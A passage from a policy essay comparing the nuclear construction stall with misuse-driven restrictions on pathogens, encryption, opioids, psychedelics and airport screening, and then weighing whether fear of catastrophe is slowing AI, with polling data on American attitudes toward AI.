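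The same table also lists China's two EPRs, a French design, at $3,200 per kilowatt, while the EPR at Flamanville in France cost more than $10,000. France, like the United States, had gone more than a decade without starting a reactor. Vogtle's builders had to train about 30,000 workers, and suppliers had to relearn how to make nuclear-grade parts.

Part of Vogtle's cost therefore resulted from the original stall. Falling demand and a shortage of money account for most of the early cancellations, so they deserve more of the blame for the lost skills than fear does.

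Forecasts that the next American plant will be much cheaper warrant caution. In a 2022 report, Koroush Shirvan of MIT estimated that the next AP1000 would cost $4,300 per kilowatt based on pre-pandemic costs, and up to $6,800 based on later ones. His 2024 estimate, which the Department of Energy uses, is $8,300. General inflation explains only part of the rise from $4,300 to $8,300.

### A second revival, with everything changing at once

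Conditions since 2024 have been better for nuclear power than at any time since the early 1970s. Polls show support at or near record levels, and technology companies want electricity for data centres. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and on 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed it up further.

Because these changes happened together, a building boom would not show which one had caused it. A failed revival would be easier to interpret, because neither public fear nor weak demand could plausibly explain it.

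Most of the new rules are very recent. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final only in October. It lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have demonstrated (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Under a second rule that month, contested hearings will start once the NRC accepts an objection as worth hearing, instead of after its staff finish their review. The target for resolving most cases is about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

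The biggest licensing success came before these rules. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade. TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, uses a coolant other than ordinary water. NRC staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months instead of the 27 they had expected, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The NRC could evidently move quickly under its existing rules. TerraPower applied under the old two-licence system and still needs a licence to operate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The company said it would begin construction within weeks, according to Modern Power Systems' *TerraPower wins first NRC permit for advanced reactor construction*.

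Large reactors have not got that far. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for up to ten AP1000s. McDermott and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* that the money would buy parts that take years to make, not pay for construction. Seven companies had signed letters of intent, and officials thought building could begin by 2030. In October a developer proposed up to six AP1000s in Kentucky, Patel (2026) reported in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*. These are plans, much like the 31 reactors of the first revival. In *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, the Department of Energy reported that most potential customers would "prefer to be fifth", after others had paid for the early mistakes.

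Companies have been keener to get more from existing plants. Three closed plants are being brought back into service, according to Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*. Palisades is likely to be the first, though it still has to pass tests before it restarts. Its owner stopped loading fuel in September when one assembly tilted, and engineers built a special machine to retrieve it, World Nuclear News reported. Constellation plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, with Microsoft buying the power. That site would be among the last to reopen if fear of accidents were still decisive.

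### What critics of the reforms fear

Combs (2026) reports in *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* that the restart has drawn criticism over safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the NRC's plan to drop ALARA, the principle that radiation exposure should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics also worry about the regulator's independence, because the White House is pressing it to move faster. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

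In November the NRC announced that its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts that provides independent review, would concentrate on new kinds of reactor and on the issues that matter most to safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support. The risk is that familiar designs will get less attention. The fire at Browns Ferry and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island both happened in conventional reactors and involved weaknesses that experts had underestimated.

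The NRC says the new hearing rule leaves its safety standards unchanged. It will take years to find out whether faster reviews miss more faults. A serious accident at a hastily approved plant would damage the revival far more than a slow review would.

### How each explanation fares

The table lists what each of the six explanations predicts and whether the prediction held. A cause whose timing doesn't match the start of the stall could still have made the stall longer or deeper.

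| Explanation | When orders stalled | Differences between countries | The two revivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand and finance | Orders fall as demand and credit tighten. Held, from 1974. | Building continues where demand grows or the state lends. Mostly held: China, South Korea. | The first fades as demand weakens. Held. The second gains from data centres. Too early to tell. |
| Construction cost | Orders fall after costs rise. Partly held: the steepest rise came later. | Building continues where costs stay low. Mostly held: China, South Korea. | Companies hold back while gas is cheaper. Held in the first; undecided in the second. |
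| Licensing and safety rules | Orders fall as rules multiply. Partly held: orders peaked in 1973, after the rules had tightened. | The stall is worst where rules change during construction. Held for the United States. | Construction follows simpler licensing. Failed in the first, where companies left licences unused; undecided in the second. |
| Accidents | Orders fall after March 1979. Failed: they had already collapsed. | Countries retreat after an accident. Held for Germany and Italy, but not China. | Fukushima ends the first. Mostly failed: the retreat had begun. |
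| Weapons stigma | Support is lowest when fear of the bomb is greatest. Failed. | Countries most exposed to the bomb avoid reactors. Failed: Japan, South Korea. | Construction follows public support. Failed in the first; undecided in the second. |
| Controls on the spread of weapons | Orders fall after the controls of 1976 to 1978. Failed: the fall came first. | Countries under embargo build less. Held for India. | American revivals do not depend on these controls. Held. India builds more once exempted in 2008. Mixed: old reactors recovered, but American and French companies built none there. |

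## What fear of misuse did to other technologies

Fear of deliberate misuse played a small part in the nuclear stall, so nuclear power tells us little about the effect of that fear by itself. Other technologies provide better evidence, either because governments wrote the rules mainly with misuse in mind or because somebody measured how much use fell afterwards. The losses ranged from almost nothing to decades in which millions of patients went without pain relief.

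### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He used a faked letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. No law barred him from owning plague, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress then passed a law in 1996 that led to a list of 42 dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents. Morse (2015), who helped lead the committee that designed these first rules, recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of them.

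In autumn 2001 letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete because the rules covered only transfers. Congress then passed two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act barred several groups, such as people convicted of serious crimes, from possessing select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory that held select agents to register, accept inspections and submit its workers' fingerprints for background checks. By the end of 2012 more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval to work with select agents.

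Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much the rules hindered research in a 2010 study, which Morse summarises. They counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, for comparison.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
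|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the price of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Research on *Klebsiella*, which was unregulated, also became more expensive, and dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

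Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the harm the rules did. Funding for both organisms grew after the attacks, and some of the money may have gone to animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, which cost far more than work at an ordinary bench. Morse points out that the study did not separate kinds of research.

Scientists published many more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after the laws than before, and more institutions took part. The fear that led to the rules also led to the funding. Each dollar bought less research, but without the anthrax letters there would almost certainly have been less anthrax research, so fear did not suppress the field as a whole. However, international collaboration on anthrax declined, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections rather than register them, though most of the evidence for this is anecdotal.

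The security benefit is just as hard to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. They made 3,412 transfers over the same period and lost one shipment. The FBI concluded that a courier's facility had destroyed it. But nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. The spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where an insider might have passed a background check. A trained microbiologist can also isolate many of the listed organisms from nature.

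Regulators did adjust the rules, and they must review the list of agents every two years. For years the same controls applied to every agent, which made work on the milder ones needlessly difficult. In 2010 President Obama therefore ordered a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel chose 13. In one survey, 93 percent of the scientists who responded agreed that the government should regulate the agents on the list. However, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the list covers whole viral genomes but not shorter stretches of dangerous genetic code.

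### Pauses on virus experiments

In 2011 scientists reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass between them. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

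In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Earlier that year, federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These incidents prompted the pause, so it was mainly a response to fear of accidents.

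The pause covered only three kinds of virus and was to last only until the government adopted a new policy. The head of an agency could also exempt urgently needed work. The Blaze (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that the pause halted 21 projects and that ten of them later received exemptions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017.

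Two flu projects waited longer. Funding for their paused experiments did not resume until 2019, more than four years after it stopped, and reviewers required changes to both. The review group examined only two other projects before 2025 and rejected the risky parts of each, according to *Research Reviews*, from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR. The group reviewed only four projects in about seven years, which could mean that the rule was well targeted or that agencies referred too few projects. Nobody has estimated what scientists would have learned from the experiments they did not do.

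The next restriction, in May 2025, was much broader. President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new abilities. NIH then suspended more than 40 research awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

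Twelve of the tuberculosis projects fell under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group argues that most of the suspended studies used ordinary techniques to find the genes that already let the bacterium survive antibiotics. NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of them safe before a senior official overruled them. These suspensions look like false positives, in which legitimate users are wrongly blocked as dangerous. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Treatment Action Group is an interested party, but the American Society for Microbiology also complained that the suspensions were "far broader than intended".

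In July 2026, the U.S. government issued a permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as easier transmission or drug resistance, and could seriously harm society. Proposals that might cross the line go to an independent board, which should answer within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited case. Earlier policies mostly started from a list of organisms, but this one relies on scientists to judge the risk themselves.

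Judging experiments by risk can catch an organism that nobody thought to list. It also leaves researchers unsure which experiments to declare, since an experiment has "potential" for harm if experts would expect the harm with a "non-trivial likelihood". A scientist who fails to declare a dangerous project can lose federal funding for up to five years, while declaring a harmless one takes only time. Cautious people will over-report, and the board will have to review the extra projects. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects flagged in 2025 were to stay suspended until agencies issued their guidance, which was due in November 2026, well over a year after the suspensions began.

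### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists had paused their own work once before. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer-causing genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

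In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. Containment would be both physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines that bound the scientists it funded.

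The guidelines did slow research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to use a maximum-containment laboratory, and flew to one at a British military research site. Its samples turned out to be contaminated with rat DNA. Genentech, founded two years earlier, built the gene from chemicals instead, which let it work under looser rules. It succeeded that year, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

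Meanwhile, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved very poor at colonising the human gut. When NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-containment laboratory, the DNA became far less infectious to mice. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments required little more than notifying a local committee.

The pause seems unlikely to have caused a large loss, though no study compares this history with a world without the pause. The strictest period lasted about four years, and a commercial drug appeared eight years after Berg's letter.

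Asilomar is often cited as a model, but the fear there was of accidents, not misuse. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and around the same time the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons. Rules meant to prevent attacks are harder to relax on evidence than rules meant to prevent accidents, because experiments can show whether a bacterium survives in the gut but are much less useful for showing what an enemy intends.

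### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their plans, so the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996. In practice, companies could freely export mass-market products only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter.

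The export limit separated encryption that a hobbyist could break from encryption that nobody could, because the length of a key determines how many possible keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test roughly 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, while trying every 128-bit key would have taken around 10²⁰ years.

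Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a weaker 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to download. Foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American companies had to turn away. In 1996 a National Research Council committee thought it plausible that American companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year, though it had little data. It also concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

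The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. It moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Online shopping and banking were still small then, so the controls probably caused only a modest direct loss of use.

US limits on the strength of exported encryption kept damaging security after they ended. Many web servers went on supporting the weak export modes so that old browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced modern browsers and servers to fall back on keys of 1990s export strength. The Logjam team found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, 15 years after the limits ended. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which messages the limits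 allowed them to read, so it is unclear whether the benefit justified the damage.

### Morphine and psychedelics

With medicines, people fear addiction and illegal sale, which are serious harms but not catastrophic misuse. These cases matter because the losses were so large.

The United Nations drug treaty of 1961 calls opioids indispensable for relieving pain. It also requires governments to license the trade and estimate their needs each year, and many governments imposed stricter rules than the treaty required. In 1985 India passed a narcotics law with long minimum prison sentences, and hospitals had to collect several licences from different offices before they could stock morphine. Many stopped trying to stock it, and medical use of morphine in India fell by about 97 percent, to 18 kilograms in 1997.

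A patient dying of cancer in severe pain needs roughly 75 milligrams of morphine a day for three months, or 6.75 grams. Eighteen kilograms would treat about 2,700 such patients, but several hundred thousand people died of cancer in India every year. The timing of the fall suggests that the law caused it. Poverty and short supply can't explain it, because India was not getting poorer and its farmers grow opium legally for the world's drug makers.

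The shortage extends far beyond India. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief reported in 2017 that the world distributed about 299 tonnes of opioids a year, measured as morphine, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. Filling the gap would have cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices. It is harder to say how much of the shortage outside India comes from drug laws, because poor countries also have few doctors, many of whom never learned to use morphine, and companies earn little from such a cheap drug. Uganda, which is much poorer than India, has let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine since 2004 and provides liquid morphine for free.

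Fear of opioid addiction is reasonable. American doctors began prescribing opioids much more freely in the late 1990s, and hundreds of thousands of Americans have since died of overdoses, first mainly from prescription pills and later from heroin and illegal fentanyl. A sensible rule would let cancer wards use opioids and stop clinics from selling them for cash, but India's law in practice blocked both.

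Restrictions on psychedelic drugs led to a different kind of loss, the loss of medical knowledge. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients, often in loosely designed trials, to treat alcoholism and depression. In 1970 Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists could still study them but needed special registration, secure storage and approval from several agencies. Trials in patients had almost stopped by the late 1970s and did not pick up again until the 2000s.

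To leave Schedule I, a drug must be shown to have a medical use, which requires trials that the schedule itself makes slow and expensive. But scheduling was not the only obstacle to psychedelic medicine. From 1962 American regulators demanded proof that a drug worked, and the early LSD trials did not provide it. LSD's manufacturer stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s. Good trials are also difficult because patients can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic or a placebo. Recent trials of psilocybin for depression look promising, so decades of delay may have deprived patients of a useful treatment, though nobody yet knows how useful.

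### Baggage screening at American airports

The best measurement of how fear of misuse affects a technology comes from airports. Before September 2001, American airports screened about 5 percent of checked bags for explosives. Congress ordered them to screen every bag by the end of 2002, and airports began on different dates. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used those dates to separate the effect of screening from everything else that was reducing air travel.

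The study compared the change in passenger numbers at airports that had started screening bags with the change at airports that had not. New York's Kennedy airport, for example, began in October 2002, and Atlanta only at the end of the year. Something else might have affected Kennedy at the same time, so the study also looked at passengers changing planes there, whose bags were not screened again. If Kennedy had become less attractive for some other reason, their numbers would have fallen too.

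Airport screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 percent overall and about 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers did not fall. On trips under 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is a real alternative, the drop was about 16 percent. Fares and flight schedules did not change enough to explain the drop.

An effect of this size is plausible. If screening added half an hour to a trip and travellers valued their time at $25 an hour, it added $12.50, or 3.8 percent, to the full cost of a typical journey of $330. At a price sensitivity of 1.6, at the low end of published estimates, demand would fall by 6 percent. The half-hour is a guess, because nobody had measured the delay.

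Some of the people who stopped flying drove, and driving is more dangerous. From an earlier study of travel after the 2001 attacks, the economists took a figure of 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer boardings:

3.2 million trips × 2.7 boardings per trip × 15 deaths per million ≈ 129 deaths

They give this toll of 129 for the last quarter of 2002, along with $1.1 billion in lost airline revenue. That date is too early, because by their own count 33 of the fifty busiest airports did not start screening until the very end of December. The 129 is better read as the toll of one quarter with screening at every airport. The ratio of 15 deaths is also rough.

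In 1988 a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. If baggage screening had kept pushing travelers from planes to cars at the same rate, about 516 more people a year would have died on the roads, and screening would have had to prevent nearly two such bombings a year to offset those deaths. The effect probably weakened. The data end in 2003, but the economists expected passengers to return as airports improved their equipment. Seven airports had already moved the machines behind the check-in desk, so passengers could hand over a bag and walk on.

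Waiting time seems to be the reason people flew less. In the same months, federal employees replaced the private guards who searched passengers, with more staff and longer training, and this had almost no effect on passenger numbers. A simulation in *On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel* supports this. On three intercity corridors in the simulation, air travel's share of the market rose from 32 to 41 percent when the average inspection time fell to an hour, and to 46 percent when it fell to half an hour.

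### Why some losses lasted

| Case | Changes to the rule | What it covered | Route for lawful users | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Review every two years | Listed organisms | Registration and background check | Dearer research, but more of it |
| Virus pause, 2014 | Ended after three years | Three kinds of virus | Exemptions for urgent work | A few projects delayed or dropped |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | New policy after 14 months | Any organism, by type of experiment | Mostly none until guidance appeared | Over 40 awards suspended |
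| Recombinant DNA | Repeated loosening from 1978 | Experiments graded by risk | Local committees | A few years' delay |
| Encryption | Loosened in 1996 and 2000 | All strong encryption | Case-by-case licences | Lost sales, weak web security |
| Morphine in India | National reform in 2014 | All medical opioids | Several licences, often unobtainable | About 97 percent of use |
| Psychedelics | Little for decades | A short list of drugs | Slow special approval | Decades of research |
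| Baggage screening | Better equipment over time | Every checked bag | None at first | About 6 percent of passengers |

Limiting a restriction to a narrow list does not seem to be enough to keep it from holding back useful work. Schedule I named specific drugs and stopped research on them for a generation, while baggage screening applied to every passenger and reduced air traffic by a few percent. These eight cases were chosen partly because they are well known, so they cannot prove a rule, and the entries in the last column are in different units.

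Giving lawful users a practical way to get permission matters more. The select-agent rules are among the strictest in the table, yet thousands of scientists passed the checks and kept working. India's law allowed medical morphine, but the licences were so hard to get that the permission meant little. So the 90-day target in the 2026 pathogen policy may matter more than its definitions, provided the board can meet it.

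How quickly a mistaken rule is revised depends partly on whom it harms. Geneticists sat on the committees that wrote the rules for their own work. Software companies could count their lost sales, and they had lawyers and lobbyists. Indian cancer patients had no lawyers or lobbyists, and most of them died within months. Reform began only after a small group of palliative-care doctors in the state of Kerala took up their case in the 1990s, and the national law didn't change for almost 20 more years.

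## Whether fear of catastrophe is slowing the use of AI

People who stand to lose from limits on AI can defend their interests far better than India's cancer patients could. Investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 American midterm elections to support friendly candidates and light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Polls that year found most Americans uneasy about AI, but it is harder to establish whether their unease deprived anyone of a useful service. People on every side of the argument appeal to the history of nuclear reactors.

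### Three lessons from the same history

In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen blamed excessive caution for stopping nuclear power and wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation on the firm's website, Sinofsky, who used to run products at Microsoft, argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it. The essay *Radical Optionality* explains that this view appeals to people because calls for rules against speculative AI risks look like the old calls to overregulate reactors, which arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean power.

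David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, describes a similar mechanism without mentioning reactors. In August 2026 he said a federal AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. American models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese models would not, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In January Sacks had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026) in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. He also accuses Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The investor Peter Thiel has published an essay in which the Antichrist uses existential risk to justify sweeping controls, according to Fortune (2026).

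These warnings rest partly on a weak reading of nuclear power's history, since slow demand and a shortage of money had already stopped reactor orders by 1975. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about cheap gas and flat demand. But rule changes during construction did add a lot of cost, so Sacks is right to care about when approval comes.

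The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worries more about what would follow an accident. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the industry, as reactor accidents did to nuclear power, so preventing one would protect the technology too. CNAS also warns against heavy-handed rules based on speculation.

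The paper's nuclear figures are too high. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide and says countries were over 90 percent less likely to build after Chernobyl, but Csereklyei found no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island and a drop of a little over half after Chernobyl. Germany and Japan support the argument better, because both shut working reactors after Fukushima.

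If CNAS is right, the test for distortion needs another term. A catastrophe does direct harm, H, and may also provoke a backlash that deprives people of useful services. Call that second loss L, net of any further harm the backlash prevents. A restriction then causes distortion only if

B > Δp × (H + L)

In the invented country with the missing reactors, one set of restrictions cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. The restrictions failed the test because they prevented only $10 billion of expected harm. If the catastrophe would also have led voters to give up $3 trillion of benefits, the restrictions would have prevented 0.005 × $5 trillion, or $25 billion, of expected losses and passed. Nobody knows how large these lost benefits, L, would be for AI, so an advocate of strict rules can make almost any rule pass by assuming that L is large.

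Some people want AI companies to imitate the nuclear industry. A former OpenAI safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before companies release their most advanced models (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Bhardwaj also thinks AI companies could learn from the nuclear industry (*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*).

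Other writers think the comparison is misleading. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that likening AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting policy, although she finds it useful as a warning about leaving huge decisions to single individuals. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to watch. AI has no such separation, because the same system that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

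Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast with AI when they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France uses it to make reactor fuel. Still, weapons controls could spare most ordinary reactors, whereas a control on what an AI model will do is more likely to restrict legitimate users too.

### What researchers take from the nuclear record

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover early attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these areas is about why reactor construction stalled, so the question that worries Andreessen gets little attention in this literature.

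Critics in the works Hatz reviewed say that, among other differences from nuclear technology, AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments don't agree on its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy would not transfer. For example, inspectors can weigh plutonium but not software, and this difference has led some researchers to propose tracking the advanced chips that AI needs. Those researchers admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that tracking them does nothing about trained models already released.

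Hatz describes the works on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. Some caution is needed, because the American nuclear framework also produced unstable rules and slow hearings. One proposal in this group would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, which would provide the kind of agreed standard that Cohen found American reactor regulators lacked. A threshold would help only if developers could measure the risk, which is hard for a terrorist attack that has never happened.

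### How AI compares with a reactor

The causes of the nuclear stall suggest where AI might be vulnerable.

| Mechanism | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per unit | Billions of dollars per plant, years before any revenue | Little for most users; developers pay for training and data centres |
| Demand | Growth in electricity use fell by more than half after 1973 | Sales of leading models are growing very fast |
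| Benefit users can see | The electricity is the same as a coal plant's | Users see the result at once |
| Suppliers | A few reactor makers | Dozens of firms in several countries |
| Permits | Federal construction and operating licences, plus state approval | No general federal licence for models; local permits for data centres |
| Halting a finished product | A government can close a plant | A company can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a downloaded one |

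A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 staked much of its capital on demand ten years ahead. Managers need much less confidence to try an AI tool, because their business can usually drop it the next month. To slow the use of AI, fear has to deter many separate users, whereas in the 1970s it could slow nuclear power by making a few dozen utilities and their lenders more cautious.

The number of suppliers also limits the effect of any one restriction. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, and that models one generation behind the best are often free to download. If a government blocks one model, most customers can switch to another, and society loses only the difference in quality. Someone planning an attack can switch too, so the restriction also does less to improve safety.

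AI is more vulnerable to delay than a reactor is. In OTA's example, a four-year delay added 14 percent to a reactor's real cost, but the plant could then run for decades. A model four years late would be obsolete. Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10 percent. A three-month wait for approval would cost the company about $1.6 billion ($65 billion × 0.10 × 0.25), and users would lose whatever the better model was worth to them beyond its price. The wait may be worth that if the review catches a dangerous fault, but not if the model is only waiting for its review to begin.

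### What Americans fear about AI

In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone who wants AI to slow down could want to keep it under human control, to protect workers, or both.

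In another September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. In the Oklahoma surveys on nuclear power, worry about accidents predicted people's views better than worry about stolen fuel did. These surveys measure different things, but fear of misuse seems more prominent in public thinking about AI than it ever was for reactors.

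In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI even if they held back development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81 percent ranked safety above staying at the forefront of innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

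The fear is widespread but may not run deep. In a poll of 3,008 voters at the turn of May and June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Since 25 percent expected extinction but ranked other issues higher, only about 2 percent both expected it and made AI a priority. Most of the 6 percent who made AI a priority therefore apparently had other reasons. The poll came before that summer's incidents with AI agents, which may have changed some minds.

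Ignorance is not the main cause of the fear either. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which already worried them much more. The experiments did not measure whether frightened people used AI less, so they don't show whether fear is slowing its use.

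### More worry and more use

Over the same period, many more Americans began using AI. The table combines Quinnipiac's September poll with its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats some questions from 2025.

| Share of American adults (%) | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44 | 55 | 53 |
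| Expect more good than harm | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37 | 51 | – |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17 | 27 | – |
| Say they have never used AI tools | 33 | 27 | – |

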